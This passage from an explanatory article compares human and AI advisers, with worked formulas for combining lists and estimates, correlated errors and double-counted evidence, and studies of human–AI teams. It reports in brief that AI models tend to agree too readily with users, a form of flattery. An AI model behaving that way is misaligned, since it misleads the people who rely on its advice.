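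A bias towards inaction might also explain some of the relationship advice in *Recognition Without Authorization*. In 153 of the posts, at least 70% of the substantial comments leaned towards leaving the partner. The models recommended leaving about half as often as the top commenters did. Yet the models used terms such as "gaslighting" and "red flags" about as often, which suggests they detected the warning signs but were less likely to say what to do about them.

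The size of this gap calls for some caution. The researcher selected these posts because commenters recommended leaving, so the human rate was bound to be high. Unsurprisingly, the gap grew for the same reason when the researcher required more agreement among the commenters.

### Which errors each side makes more often

The table below combines these comparisons with the earlier evidence. "Both" means that AI did worse in some comparisons and people did worse in others. "Neither" means that no direct comparison has shown a difference. Strong evidence would require several studies with current models and the kinds of human advisers people actually consult, and none of the errors has such evidence.

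| Error | Who makes it more often | Strength of evidence | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Omitting effects on other people | Both | Weak | AI did worse than experts in Simon and Siebert's study; its results against lay people in *Discerning What Matters* were mixed |
| Omitting effects that come later | Neither | None | No study has compared them directly |
| Omitting the person's own goals | Neither | None | Students forgot about half of theirs, but no AI did the same task |
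| Omitting risks when asked to list them | People | Weak | One comparison with experts, in *Beyond Words* |
| Failing to ask for missing case facts | AI | Weak | One comparison, by Shaikh and colleagues |
| Omitting technical detail | Both | Moderate | People gave less than the AI in Maier and colleagues' chats; AIs gave less than the experts in Arnal and colleagues' test |
| Underestimating cost and resistance | AI | Weak | Experts' comments on ten papers, in Ke and colleagues' study |
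| Agreeing too readily with the user | AI | Moderate | Cheng and colleagues, and Maier and colleagues |
| Leaning too far towards inaction | AI | Moderate | Cheung, Maier and Lieder, with models from 2024 |
| Changing the answer when the wording changes | AI | Moderate | Cheung, Maier and Lieder, with models from 2024 |

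## When can two imperfect advisers beat the better one?

The woman with the job offer gains from asking both her friend and the LLM only if they don't make all the same mistakes. How much she can gain also depends on whether she asks them for considerations or for a numerical estimate, because two lists combine differently from two numbers.

### Advice as a list

Suppose the friend misses 40% of the considerations that matter and the LLM misses 30%. If she reads both lists, she misses only what neither of them mentioned. If their omissions are independent, so that the LLM is no more likely to miss something when the friend has missed it, this share is:

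0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12

She would then miss 12%, compared with 30% if she asked only the LLM. But if the friend misses everything that the LLM misses, she still misses 30%. For cases in between, let h and a be the shares that the human and the AI miss, and r the correlation between their omissions:

share that both miss = h × a + r × √(h(1 − h) × a(1 − a))

With a correlation of 0.4, for example, both miss 21%.

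Full independence is unlikely, because some considerations are harder to think of than others. Suppose half of them are obvious and half are obscure. The friend misses 10% of the obvious ones and 70% of the obscure ones, while the LLM misses 5% and 55%. Their overall rates are still 40% and 30%, and their omissions are independent within each half. But together they now miss 19.5% of all considerations, because both do badly on the obscure half.

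The two-part claim describes the opposite pattern. Suppose half of the considerations are side effects and half are specifics. The friend misses 10% of the side effects and 70% of the specifics, while the LLM misses 55% of the side effects and 5% of the specifics. Their overall miss rates are the same as before, but together they miss only 4.5% of all considerations.

| Pattern of omissions | Share that both miss |
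| --- | --- |
| The advisers never miss the same thing | 0% |
| Each is strong where the other is weak | 4.5% |
| Independent | 12% |
| Both struggle with the same half | 19.5% |
| The friend misses everything the LLM misses | 30% |

Comparisons of human and AI advice have so far not found such a clean division, though the claim would matter a good deal if it were true.

A combined list is never less complete than the better of the two. The friend only has to mention one relevant thing that the LLM left out for the combination to be more complete than either list alone. By this measure, complementarity is easy to achieve. The catch is that the second list also brings irrelevant items, which take time to read and can distract her from the relevant ones:

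net gain = (new relevant items × value of each) − (irrelevant items × cost of each)

If there are ten relevant considerations and omissions are independent, the LLM adds an average of 2.8 to the six that the friend mentioned. If the benefit of each added consideration is ten times the burden of reading and dismissing an irrelevant item, the LLM's list is worth having as long as it contains fewer than 28 irrelevant items. With a correlation of 0.4 between omissions, the LLM adds an average of only 1.9 relevant items, and the limit falls to 19. The limit would be much lower if a plausible but irrelevant worry could lead her to turn down a good job.

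### How far real lists overlap

Some of the best evidence on combining lists comes from reviews of scientific papers, where both people and AIs look for flaws. In a case study in *PRISM* (2026), human reviewers found 14 valid flaws in a paper and an AI reviewer found 14 different ones, making a combined list of 28. The AI was more systematic about gaps in the method and limits on where the results applied. The gain is impressive, but this is a single case, and the combined list can't show how many flaws both sides missed. If they had searched independently, the lack of overlap would suggest that the paper had far more than 28 flaws.

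Human and AI accounts of the same thing often have much more in common. *From Policy Documents to Structured Survey Responses* (2026) compares how survey participants and LLMs describe government policies, and reports high overlap in 74% of cases. Where they differed, the LLMs tended to give more procedural detail, and the people put more emphasis on context and society. This fits the two-part claim quite well, although the task was to describe policies, not give advice. Earlier research by Liang and colleagues on reviews of scientific papers points the other way, because GPT-4 emphasised broader implications and gave too little weight to novelty.

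A second AI may add less to an AI's advice than a person would. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), LLMs and experts listed the limitations of cancer studies. The LLMs tended to list the same limitations as each other, while each expert's list generally differed from those of the LLMs and the other experts. An expert might therefore gain as much from a second expert as from an AI.

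Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) show in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* how often AI models can miss the same errors. They inserted errors into papers and had six models look for them with the same reviewing software. The best model, GPT-5.5, missed 28.4% of the errors, and the worst missed 67%. Together, the six still missed 16.7%. Nguyen and colleagues treat the improvement as evidence that the models complement each other, which is partly true. But if the models had missed errors independently, together they would have missed fewer than 1%.

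In the same research, when the public used the software, its comments received only 1.44 likes for every dislike, and most complaints were about false alarms and trivial points. GPT-5.5 produced about 19 comments per paper in one of the tests, so an author might have to dismiss several to find the useful ones.

### Advice as an estimate

A bad estimate can make the combined answer worse, which an incomplete list can't do. Suppose the woman wants to know how much money she would have left each week after tax and rent. The LLM's typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is £10 and her friend's is £14. Neither tends to guess too high or too low.

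She takes a weighted average, giving the LLM's estimate a weight of w and the friend's a weight of 1 − w. Her error is then:

combined error = w × (AI's error) + (1 − w) × (human's error)

To find the typical size of this error, square both sides and take the average over many such estimates. With A and H for the typical errors of the AI and the human, and r for the correlation between their errors, the result is:

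(typical combined error)² = w²A² + (1 − w)²H² + 2w(1 − w)rAH

The last term is zero when the errors are unrelated. A plain average (w = 0.5) then has a typical error of √(25 + 49) = £8.60, which is lower than either adviser's. The friend is less accurate than the LLM but still useful, because their errors often cancel out.

Positively correlated errors cancel less often. At a correlation of 0.6, the last term adds 42 to the squared error, and the plain average has a typical error of £10.80. She would have done better to ignore her friend. Giving the LLM's estimate 87.5% of the weight would be slightly better still, with a typical error of £9.90.

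| Correlation of errors | Error of a plain average | Error with the best weights | Best weight on the AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.3 | £7.30 | £6.90 | 63% |
| 0 | £8.60 | £8.10 | 66% |
| 0.4 | £10.10 | £9.50 | 76% |
| 0.6 | £10.80 | £9.90 | 87.5% |
| 0.8 | £11.40 | £10.00 | 100% |

To find when the friend can help at all, start with the LLM's estimate and move it slightly towards the friend's. This reduces the error only if:

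r < A / H

Here the limit is 10/14, or about 0.71. A plain average is less forgiving, because it gives the weaker adviser half the weight. It beats the LLM only if:

r < (3A² − H²) / (2AH)

This limit is about 0.37. (Above 0.71, the formula for the best weights gives the friend a negative weight, so the woman would move away from whatever figure the friend suggested. This reduces the error on paper, but only if she knows the correlation precisely, so the table leaves it out.)

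The same result explains why a weaker adviser can be more valuable than a stronger one. The squared error of a plain average equals the advisers' average squared error minus a term that grows with the difference between their answers. In the example, the plain average's squared error is 148 − 74 = 74 when the advisers' errors are unrelated and 148 − 32 = 116 when the errors have a correlation of 0.6. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) applies this principle to groups of AI forecasters. Grok 4 was the third most accurate model on its own but the hardest to replace in the best group, because its forecasts differed most from the others.

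Averaging can't remove an error that the advisers share. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three older models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) for the probability of "yes" on 568 forecasting questions. All three models' estimates were too high on average, by 7 to 14 percentage points. An average of the three would still be about 11 points too high.

### Choosing between two answers

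She can't average the answers to many questions, such as whether her contract contains a repayment clause. She has to choose one adviser's answer, and if both are wrong, either choice is wrong. The formula for shared omissions also gives the share of questions that both get wrong, if h and a now stand for how often each adviser is wrong.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI answers to 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was lying. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 65.3%. At least one of the two was right 78% of the time, so someone who always knew which to trust could beat the AI by almost 13 percentage points. That possible gain is large, but the researchers deliberately chose tasks that AI models often got wrong.

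The table below compares this result with others, calculated from each study's counts of right and wrong answers. The medical data come from the studies that Campagner and colleagues collected, and the research pitches from *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026).

| Task | Human wrong | AI wrong | Both wrong if errors were unrelated | Both actually wrong |
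| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI safety questions | 37.5% | 34.7% | 13.0% | 22.0% |
| Reading heart traces | 40.7% | 30.0% | 12.2% | 20.1% |
| Diagnosing bowel lesions | 23.1% | 27.1% | 6.3% | 13.0% |
| Finding spinal fractures | 21.2% | 22.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| Judging research pitches | 58.4% | 37.1% | 21.7% | 22.5% |

The error rates for heart traces happen to be close to the 40% and 30% in the list example. But the person and the AI were both wrong on the same case 20% of the time, not the 12% that chance would predict. The AI in that study was simulated, so the overlap partly reflects which cases the researchers made it get wrong. The bowel and spinal studies used real AI systems. People and AIs shared errors about twice as often as chance would predict in the bowel study, and hardly more often than chance in the spinal study. The research-pitch study had a small sample of 89.

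Across the seven medical data sets, the counts imply correlations between 0.01 and 0.37. These systems classified images and heart traces, so the results are weak evidence about LLMs. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that its authors know of no published count of errors shared by an LLM and unaided clinicians on a hospital's own cases.

AI models shared more errors with each other than with people in the studies that measured both. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between people and AI and 0.60 between Claude Sonnet and Gemini. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of fake legal evidence based on 999 images, the correlations were 0.26 to 0.34 between people and AI and 0.66 to 0.84 between AI models. If the LLM gives an uncertain answer about the repayment clause, the woman will probably learn more from a knowledgeable person than from another LLM of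 similar quality.

After people see an AI's suggestions, their errors can also become more like the AI's. When Claude was wrong, people working alone were right 36.7% of the time, but people who saw three possible answers from it were right only 20.6% of the time. The comparison was not randomised, but it gives her a reason to ask her friend before showing the friend what the LLM wrote.

Even a large potential gain is hard to achieve. Shi and colleagues tried many rules for choosing between the human and AI answers, based on measures such as how confident each was. On average, the best rule in each set-up was 0.3 points less accurate than always using the better source.

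### Is there a cut-off for correlation?

*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) proposes a threshold for how correlated two advisers' errors can be before combining their advice can no longer help. It applies to yes-or-no questions where someone uses the advisers' confidence to choose between two answers. According to the paper's plain-language explanation, two advisers who are each right 80% of the time can do better together only if the correlation between their errors is below 0.8.

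This conflicts with their formula. For two advisers with the same accuracy, a, the formula simplifies to:

threshold = a² / (1 − a)

Guo and colleagues say that the threshold for the correlation between advisers' errors roughly equals the advisers' accuracy. The formula does give 0.5 at 50% accuracy, but at 80% it gives 3.2. A correlation can't exceed 1, so any pair of advisers with 80% accuracy would meet the threshold. According to a footnote, the formula is exact only for advisers who are barely better than chance, so it is a poor guide at 80% accuracy. Guo and colleagues also write that near-perfect advisers need almost unrelated errors, but a threshold roughly equal to accuracy would rise towards 1 as advisers improved, allowing their errors to be more closely related.

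If two advisers are each right 80% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, both are wrong on 16.8% of questions. Always picking the right adviser when they disagree would raise accuracy to 83.2%. Because the advisers are equally accurate, each is right in half of their disagreements, so any clue that identifies the right one more than half the time produces some gain. A high correlation makes that gain small but doesn't rule it out. If one adviser is more accurate, the clue has to be better, as in the earlier example, which required settling four out of five disagreements correctly.

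The same paper's data do suggest that less correlated errors make a gain more likely, although it would be a mistake to rely on an exact cut-off. Among 4,000 human–AI pairs who classified images, those below the proposed threshold improved on their better member by 4.2% on average, while those above it improved by a statistically insignificant 0.3%.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Agreement between two advisers is much less informative when they rely on the same evidence. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. If one flags a patient and the other's opinion is unknown, the chance of disease is 6.5%. If both flag the patient based on separate evidence, it is 83.1%. But if the AI repeats the doctor's reading of the same test, the chance is still 6.5%,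 and a patient who treats the two opinions as independent will be far too worried.

Amin and colleagues built a mathematical model of someone who makes this mistake. The person has some evidence, receives an estimate from an AI, and combines the two as if they had nothing in common. The model measures the strength of evidence by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its errors. It uses four quantities:

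- **τ₀:** the precision of what anyone would know beforehand.
- **τ_H:** the precision of the human's own evidence.
- **τ_A:** the precision of the AI's evidence.
- **λ:** the share of the AI's evidence that the human already has.

The average squared error, or loss, of the person who uses the AI is:

loss = 1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

The first part is the loss if all the evidence were separate. The second part is the penalty for overlap, since shared evidence adds no new information and is counted twice. The loss is 1/(τ₀ + τ_H) for the human alone and 1/(τ₀ + τ_A) for the AI alone.

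The table below shows some cases with τ₀ and τ_H both set to 1. The last column shows how well the person would do if they correctly allowed for the overlap.

| Strength of AI's evidence (τ_A) | Overlap (λ) | Human alone | AI alone | Human with AI, double-counting | Human with AI, allowing for overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
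| 1 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 30% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

If the overlap is below 50%, even someone who double-counts does better with the AI than alone. Above 50%, a weak AI makes that person's estimates worse, and only a strong enough one improves them. Complementarity becomes impossible for someone who double-counts once the overlap exceeds:

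½ + τ_H / (2(τ₀ + τ_H))

In this example the limit is 75% overlap, so at 80% a person who double-counts the shared evidence never beats the better of the two, however strong the AI is. If the AI's evidence is exactly as strong as the person's, the person does worse with the AI than either would alone, even though the AI has new evidence the person could have used.

The last row shows a different problem. Because the AI is so much stronger, the person makes its estimate worse by giving too much weight to their own evidence. Amin and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently capable AI will always do better alone. This depends on their assumption that people never learn to allow for overlap, since someone who did would always improve the AI's estimate at least a little.

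Double-counting is a particular risk with personal advice because the person asking supplies much of the evidence. If the woman tells both the friend and the LLM that her current boss is impossible, and both advise her to leave, they may agree mostly because she gave them the same description.

### When the AI's quality is unknown

The best weights also depend on how accurate the AI is, which people often don't know. An LLM can predict the results of a hundred experiments in an afternoon, but running those experiments to check its predictions could take years. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) ask whether a person who doesn't know how accurate the AI is can still be sure of benefiting from it.

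In Byun and Wilder's model, the person knows how accurate their own estimates are and how those estimates relate to the AI's, but not how closely the AI's estimates follow the truth. Byun and Wilder look for a rule that does better than ignoring the AI at every level of AI quality the person considers possible. They call this complementarity, but they compare the result only with the human alone, so it is augmentation in the sense used here.

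If the person knew the AI's quality exactly, almost any new information in its estimates would help. Without that knowledge, the person can guarantee a gain if the AI follows the truth to at least some minimum degree and its errors are unrelated to the person's own, or tend to go in the opposite direction. If the errors may be positively related, their Proposition 3.6 gives the exact condition for a guaranteed gain:

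γ < δ × Var(φ_H | θ) / Var(φ_H)

Here θ is the truth and φ_H is the human's estimate. The symbols δ and γ are covariances, which measure how far two quantities rise and fall together:

- **δ** is the lowest covariance between the AI's estimate and the truth that the person considers possible.
- **γ** is the highest covariance between the human's errors and the AI's errors that the person considers possible.
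- **Var(φ_H | θ) / Var(φ_H)** is the share of the variation in the human's estimates that comes from error.

In words, the AI's minimum usefulness, scaled by how noisy the human is, must be greater than the most error the two could share. This condition is easier to meet when the human is a poor judge. Because the model assumes that the human's estimates are scaled correctly, the condition amounts to requiring that, even in the worst case, the AI's estimates follow the truth more closely than they follow the human's estimates.

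The largest improvement in squared error that the person can guarantee is:

(δ × Var(φ_H | θ) / Var(φ_H) − γ)² / Var(φ_AI)

where φ_AI is the AI's estimate. Suppose the human's squared error is 50, half the variation in the human's estimates is error, δ is 40, and the variance of the AI's estimates is 100. If γ is 0, the person can guarantee a reduction of 4, to 46. If γ is 10, the guaranteed reduction is only 1. If γ is 20, there is no guarantee at all. A modest amount of shared error can therefore remove most of the guaranteed gain.

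But a guarantee is a demanding standard. Someone who thinks an AI will probably help but might do slight harm could reasonably use it. The proposition explains why it is hard to be certain of a gain, but it doesn't show that gains are rare.

### What the forecasting data show

Byun and Wilder then measured how human and AI errors relate in two sets of forecasts. The first used GPT-5 and 181 questions about future events from ForecastBench. In the second, people and GPT-5-mini predicted the size of the effect in each of 43 survey experiments from TESS, an American programme that runs experiments for social scientists.

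The errors were positively correlated in both sets. Byun and Wilder tried prompts meant to make the AI's errors differ from people's, for example by asking it to reason differently or to correct for likely human mistakes. Of the 12 combinations of prompt and data set, only a "contrarian" prompt on the TESS experiments made the correlation negative. In that prompt, they told the model to make an unreasonable prediction in the opposite direction from typical forecasters.

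| Measure | ForecastBench | TESS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation of errors, ordinary prompt | 0.963 | 0.216 |
| Correlation of errors, contrarian prompt | 0.498 | −0.338 |
| Squared error, human alone (after rescaling) | 0.154 | 0.00524 |
| Squared error, combined, ordinary prompt | 0.154 | 0.00510 |
| Squared error, combined, contrarian prompt | 0.153 | 0.00490 |

On TESS, the contrarian prompt made the model's own predictions worse, raising their squared error from 0.0285 to 0.0351. But it made them more useful when combined with the human's, increasing the improvement over the human alone from 2.7% to 6.5%. This illustrates the theory well, though with only 43 experiments the difference could be due to chance.

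The ForecastBench figures may be unreliable. Before rescaling, the human forecasts had a squared error of 0.514, about twice the 0.25 that someone would score by answering "50%" to every yes-or-no question. The human crowd in Spiro's study scored 0.084. GPT-5's squared error also fell from 0.451 to 0.216 when it was told to be unreasonable. Both results suggest a problem with the data or the scoring, so the correlation of 0.963 is weak evidence of how similar human and AI judgement are.

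Correlations between forecasters' errors can be misleading even when the data are sound, because the outcome affects every forecaster's error. A forecast of 60% is 40 points too low if the event happens and 60 points too high if it doesn't. Two people who know nothing about a set of questions might each pick random numbers, usually within about ten points of 50%. Their forecasts would be unrelated, but if half the answers turned out to be "yes", their errors would have a correlation of about 0.96. The same effect probably inflates the average correlation of 0.77 that Spiro found between the three AI models' errors.

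Byun and Wilder also tested whether weights learned on some topics work on others. They often did, but for experiments on attitudes to immigration, weights learned from other topics produced about six times the squared error of weights learned from that topic. A person therefore can't safely assume that an LLM's advice deserves the same weight on careers as it did on tax.

### From forecasts to omissions

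These forecasting results apply only partly to omissions. Much of the error in a forecast comes from events that nobody could have predicted, but an adviser who forgets the woman's father has missed something they could have noticed. She therefore can't use a correlation between forecasting errors to work out how often her friend and the LLM will forget the same thing. None of these studies measured how often that happens in personal advice.

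Correlated mistakes also matter less for lists than for estimates. With typical errors of 10 and 14, a correlation of 0.6 makes a plain average less accurate than the AI alone. In the list example, the same correlation would still reduce the share of missed considerations from 30% to 25.5%, because the friend's omissions can't remove items from the LLM's list. The woman can benefit from a good point by either adviser without knowing which is more reliable, provided she can recognise that the point is good.

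Double-counting also matters less. If both advisers mention the repayment clause, it is still one item on her list, but she may think it more important because she heard it twice. She also has to decide eventually how much each item matters. If she relies on her advisers for that, the problems with combining estimates return.

The contrarian prompt may be more useful for lists than for forecasts. In a forecast, it deliberately makes the AI's answer worse, and the person must weight the advice correctly to benefit. If she instead shows the LLM her friend's list and asks what is missing, a bad answer wastes only the time she spends dismissing a few irrelevant items. Byun and Wilder suggest training models to add what people lack, but she can try this request with an ordinary LLM.

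## How often do people and AI together beat the better of the two?

On average, people and AI together have done better than people alone, but not as well as whichever of the two did better alone. The best-known evidence is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) screened 5,126 papers and found 74 that reported scores for people alone, AI alone and the two together. These papers covered 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and gave 370 comparisons.

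Some experiments measured accuracy and others measured errors or quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to a common scale called Hedges' g:

g = c × (average score of the combination − average score of the baseline) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores vary around their average, and c, which is slightly below 1, corrects for small samples. Suppose people working alone average 60 out of 100 on a task, with a standard deviation of 10. If they average 65 with an AI, g is about 0.5.

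On average, people and AI together scored higher than people alone, with a g of 0.64, or 6.4 points in this example. If scores follow a bell curve, the average combination would beat about 74% of people working alone. But combinations scored lower on average than the better of the two working alone, with a g of −0.23, or a loss of 2.3 points. About 98% of the variation between results came from real differences between the experiments rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any particular task.

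### Which combinations gained

| Experiments | g against the better of the two | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Deciding between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating something open-ended | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| People better than AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024) counts diagnosing patients and spotting deepfakes as decision tasks, and summarising social media posts as a creation task. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but the gain in creation tasks was not, perhaps because only 34 of the comparisons involved them. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creating something usually takes both insight, which people are good at, and routine work, which an AI can take over.

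Advice can involve both kinds of task. "Should I take the job?" has only a few possible answers, but working out who the move would affect is open-ended. The woman with the job offer might therefore gain more by asking her friend and the LLM what to consider than by asking each whether she should take the job.

How strong the AI was relative to people mattered even more than the type of task. When the AI was stronger, the combinations beat people alone by 0.74 standard deviations but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. The AI's lead over people was therefore roughly 1.3 standard deviations, and working together closed a little over half of that gap.

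Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one earlier study, which used an AI that was 73% accurate on both. People classified images of birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, they were only 55% accurate alone, barely better than guessing. With the AI they reached 69%, which was still lower than if they had always followed its answer.

Vaccaro and colleagues favour the explanation that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. A simpler explanation is that people may tend to stay close to their own judgement, and a person made the final decision in more than 95% of these systems. People who are better than the AI would then only need to accept a few good corrections, while those who are worse would need to abandon their own answer most of the time.

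### Whether newer AI has changed the result

Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI, such as image classifiers, not LLMs. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022–23, an early sign that the losses might be disappearing.

A larger review suggests that the losses have continued. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, included only studies of generative AI, such as LLMs and image generators. AI agents found the papers and extracted the results. By 26 October 2026 they had collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first review.

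| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kind of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| g against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| g against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Comparisons with the better of the two | 370 | 171 |

The loss shrank to −0.20 when the researchers excluded eight unusual experiments, but remained statistically significant.

How far this result applies is still unclear, because only 54 of the 451 experiments tested the AI alone. Researchers might be more likely to do so when they suspect that the AI is better, which would make losses look more common than they are. The review also included only peer-reviewed work, and peer review takes time, so few of its experiments probably used the leading models of late 2026.

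Using AI agents to read the papers is a smaller concern. A model from a different company checked the figures extracted from 30 papers and found no errors, although two models can miss the same mistake. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage.

### An inventory game that people and AI won together

Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, found a clear gain. The 69 participants in their classroom experiment played a game based on real sales of fashion products. Each round, they saw their stock, recent demand and the expected delivery time, then decided how much to order. Leftover stock cost money to store, and customers who found a product out of stock did not come back for it later.

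A score of 1 meant meeting all demand with no leftover stock, which is practically impossible. Every player received a recommendation from a standard formula, which sets a target stock level and orders enough to reach it. In some games, players also got advice from an LLM, Gemini 3 Flash, which received the formula's recommendation and gave its own with an explanation.

| Who decided | Help available | Average score |
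| --- | --- | --- |
| Formula | None | 0.376 |
| Person | Formula | 0.466 |
| LLM | Formula | 0.482 |
| Person | Formula and LLM | 0.534 |
| LLM | Formula, and guidance from a person every four rounds | 0.464 |

People who made the decisions with the LLM's advice scored about 10% more than the LLM did alone. When people gave the LLM only occasional guidance, it scored slightly less than it did alone, though the difference could be due to chance.

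The people who played without the LLM still had the formula. The LLM had it too, so this was a fair way to find out what each added to the other. It was also a harder test for the combination than a comparison with unaided people, who would probably have scored lower.

The LLM was better than the average person by only 0.016, which may partly explain why this combination avoided the usual loss.

#### How many people gained

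An average gain doesn't prove that any player did better with the LLM than either would have done alone. The average would also rise if weak players copied the LLM and strong players ignored it.

Baek and colleagues could not observe the same person playing the same game with and without the LLM, so they compared people who played with it to people who played without it. For each person who played without it, they took the higher of that person's score and the LLM's average score. If 70% of these scores were at or below some level, but only 40% of the people with LLM advice scored that low, the advice must have raised at least 30% of people above that level. They used the level with the largest gap in each of the three games, and estimated that the advice helped at least 60%, 30% and 36% of people beat the higher of their own score and the LLM's average.

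These estimates may be too high, because the LLM's performance varied between runs. If its advice varied as much between players, someone who accepted every recommendation would beat the LLM's average about half the time by luck. In the second game, 70% of people without the LLM scored no higher than its average. If all people like them had copied the LLM and everyone else had ignored it, about 35% of participants would seem to have gained, more than the 30% that Baek and colleagues estimated.

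Luck of this kind cancels out in the average scores, so it doesn't undermine the overall gain of 10%. But when the researchers averaged each person's gain over the better of that person and the LLM, only the first of the three games showed a clear improvement.

#### What people noticed

In one game, some orders never arrived. The formula kept counting them as on their way, so it recommended ordering too little. The LLM sometimes detected the problem and sometimes followed the formula. In the later rounds, people consistently ordered more than the LLM suggested.

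People also reacted to sudden changes in demand. In summer, they ordered fewer blazers than the LLM recommended, and as autumn approached, they ordered more than it recommended.

But the LLM had improved on the formula in much the same ways, by noticing lost orders, changes in demand and seasonal effects. Baek and colleagues conclude that people and the LLM contributed the same type of reasoning, and that combining them helped because they sometimes made different mistakes. The experiment is good evidence that combining people and AI can work, but it doesn't support the idea that each supplies what the other typically lacks. The woman's friend and her LLM could both be fairly good at spotting side effects, and she could still benefit from asking both.

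### Other gains

In the house-price experiment by Hemmer and colleagues, people had information that the AI lacked. The AI estimated prices from a table of facts about each house, and people saw both its estimate and a photograph of the house. In the second experiment, people classified images with one of two AI models. One model's strengths differed more from people's than the other's did.

In both experiments, the combination beat both the human alone and the AI alone. A greater difference between the two increased both the possible gain and the gain that teams achieved. Much of the possible gain came from cases where one was more accurate than the other, so people did not need to think of an answer that neither had.

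However, Hemmer and colleagues deliberately kept the photograph from the AI, and many current models could have examined it.

#### Pooled diagnoses

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, combined physicians' and LLMs' lists of possible diagnoses for 2,133 written medical cases. The physicians gave 40,762 responses on an online platform. Five LLMs from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each listed the five most likely diagnoses for every case.

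The researchers gave each diagnosis a score by adding up the contributions of everyone who had listed it:

score of a diagnosis = sum of (adviser's weight / rank the adviser gave it)

More accurate advisers had more weight. For example, suppose a physician with a weight of 1 lists a blood clot first and pneumonia second, while an LLM with a weight of 1.2 lists pneumonia first and a blood clot third. The blood clot scores 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 and pneumonia scores 0.5 + 1.2 = 1.7, so pneumonia ranks first on the combined list.

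Groups with both physicians and LLMs did better than groups of only physicians or only LLMs. The five LLMs together outperformed 85% of individual physicians, but adding a single physician improved their diagnoses.

This worked because physicians and LLMs often missed different diagnoses. Physicians left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 49% of cases, and the LLMs did so in 34–54%, depending on the model. Physicians listed the correct diagnosis in 30–38% of the cases an LLM missed, and LLMs listed it in 31–51% of the cases a physician missed. For the best LLM, these figures imply that both missed it in about 24% of cases, compared with about 17% if their omissions had been unrelated. Their omissions overlapped more than chance would predict, but combining the lists could still improve considerably on either alone.

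Of all the successes, this is the closest to combining lists of considerations. A formula combined the answers, so nobody had to decide which adviser to trust. But the comparison may underrate physicians. They could submit as few as one diagnosis, while each LLM had to give five and so had more chances to include the right one. Both sides also had only the case descriptions, so physicians couldn't learn more by talking to the patient.

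#### Working together in conversation

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The participants answered some questions alone, then others in conversation with either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Working alone, people were right 55.5% of the time, GPT-4o 71% and Llama 39%.

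Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Llama raised it by 16. Adding these gains to the human score gives about 80% with GPT-4o and 72% with Llama, in each case higher than the person or the model alone. The GPT-4o result is notable because GPT-4o was much stronger than the average person, and in such cases Vaccaro and colleagues usually found that people and AI together did worse than the AI alone.

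People even improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone, so they were not just copying its answers. This improvement helps the person who needs an answer, even though some of it may have come from the AI. A model that fails when asked once might succeed after someone rephrases the question or challenges its reasoning.

The people who did best alone did not always do best with AI. By the most cautious estimate, 38% of the variation in people's ability to work with AI was unrelated to their ability to solve the problems alone. People who were better at working out what the AI knew tended to do better with it, but not on their own. So a friend with no special knowledge of employment contracts might still be good at getting useful advice about them from an LLM.

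#### Advice that people follow

Advice can also do more good because people are more willing to follow it. In the field experiment in *My Advisor, Her AI, and Me*, a large European savings bank gave some customers investment advice from an AI alone and gave others advice that a human banker had finalised with the AI's help.

The banker's involvement did not reduce the quality of the advice. Customers followed the joint advice more closely, especially for riskier investments, and were financially better off as a result. Further analysis and an online experiment suggest that they did so because a human's involvement made the advice more emotionally appealing, not because they thought it was more accurate.

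Customers benefited from having both a banker and an AI, but they could have gained even if the advice was no better, so the experiment isn't good evidence that the two had complementary knowledge. The same effect could be harmful, because customers who trust a banker's involvement might be just as willing to follow bad advice. Similarly, the friend's approval could persuade the woman to act on an LLM's suggestion without improving the suggestion.

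### Failures that averages hide

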